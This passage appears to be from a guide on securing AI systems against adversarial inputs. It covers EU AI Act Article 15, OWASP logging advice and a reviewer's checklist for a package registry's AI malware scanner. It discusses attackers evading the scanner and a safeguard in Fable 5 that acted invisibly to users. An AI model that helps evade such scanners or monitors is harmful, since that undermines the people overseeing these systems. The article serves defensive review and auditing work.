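Article 15 of the EU AI Act mentions adversarial examples by name. It applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses credit, and to AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err, and to limit their effects. The same duty covers poisoned training data and attacks on confidential information.

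The article does not set a maximum attack success rate or prescribe a particular test. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but accuracy measured on ordinary data could be very different from accuracy under attack. The article also lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, so a provider has good reason to document and test the fallback.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them with an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The invented registry's scanner would probably not count as high-risk, because malware scanning for a package site isn't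 among the uses the Act lists.

OWASP's comparison shows that two ISO standards cover part of its advice on monitoring. ISO 27002, a catalogue of security measures, requires logging and monitoring but doesn't describe patterns typical of attacks on AI. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, covers monitoring only in general terms. A registry could therefore have good general logs without recording which uploads its scanner refused.

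OWASP's guide recommends recording the versions of the model and its instructions, the time taken, any warning signs and any filtering or blocking. For a system that retrieves documents, the log should identify every document the model received, so that an investigator can trace a refusal to the page that caused it. Because a language model may answer the same input differently each time, OWASP advises storing the input, settings and output together in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed. It also recommends hiding confidence scores from users, though this does little against an attacker who can practise on a similar model. The guide leaves each operator to set limits on use based on its risk analysis and usage data.

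### What a reviewer should demand

A reviewer may be an auditor, a customer or a manager who has to approve the system. Evtimov and colleagues repeat the long-standing advice that a system's designers should not be the only people who assess its security. The reviewer doesn't have to repeat the tests but does need answers that somebody could check. For the registry, they might look like this:

| Subject | Too vague | Specific enough to check |
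|---|---|---|
| Attacker | "Malicious users" | "A malware author with up to three accounts, who sees only whether a package appears" |
| Error rates under attack | "95% detection" | "With half of attackers using the best evasion we found, the scanner misses 48% of malicious packages. With a saboteur adding text to other people's projects, it flags 2% of harmless ones" |
| Refusals | "The system handles them" | "The scanner refused 510 packages. The second check passed 492 and flagged 18, and reviewers decided on all 18 within a day" |
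| Next test | "Regularly" | "1 February 2027, and after any change to the model, its instructions or its safeguards" |

The relevant error rates depend on which attacker the report names. If the report assumes an attacker with three accounts but new accounts are free, the reviewer should ask for the results with thirty. The reviewer should also ask for both error rates at the same settings, because stopping one attack can cause more false alarms elsewhere, as the July change to Fable 5 showed.

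Some refusals may leave no trace in the operator's records. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces a statement in which Anthropic admits that it launched Fable 5 with a safeguard against requests about developing advanced AI models, and that users could not see when it acted. Anthropic argued that it could aim hidden safeguards more narrowly and release them sooner, because attackers can't easily probe what they can't see. It then called this the wrong trade-off and made the switch to another model visible. A registry can't send a package to a second check unless it is notified that the first didn't run properly, so the reviewer should ask the vendor whether every intervention produces a machine-readable signal.

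The cause of a refusal may also be hard to find. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the safeguards examine files, search results and connected services as well as the user's message. The record of a refusal should therefore include everything the model received.

The retest date should depend on how often the system changes. Anthropic announced four changes to Fable's safeguards in the five months after its launch, so a registry that tested its scanner once a year could have relied on results that predated all four. If the date passes without a new test, the registry should stop using the old error rates in its risk calculation and send more of what the scanner passes to the second check until it has new rates.
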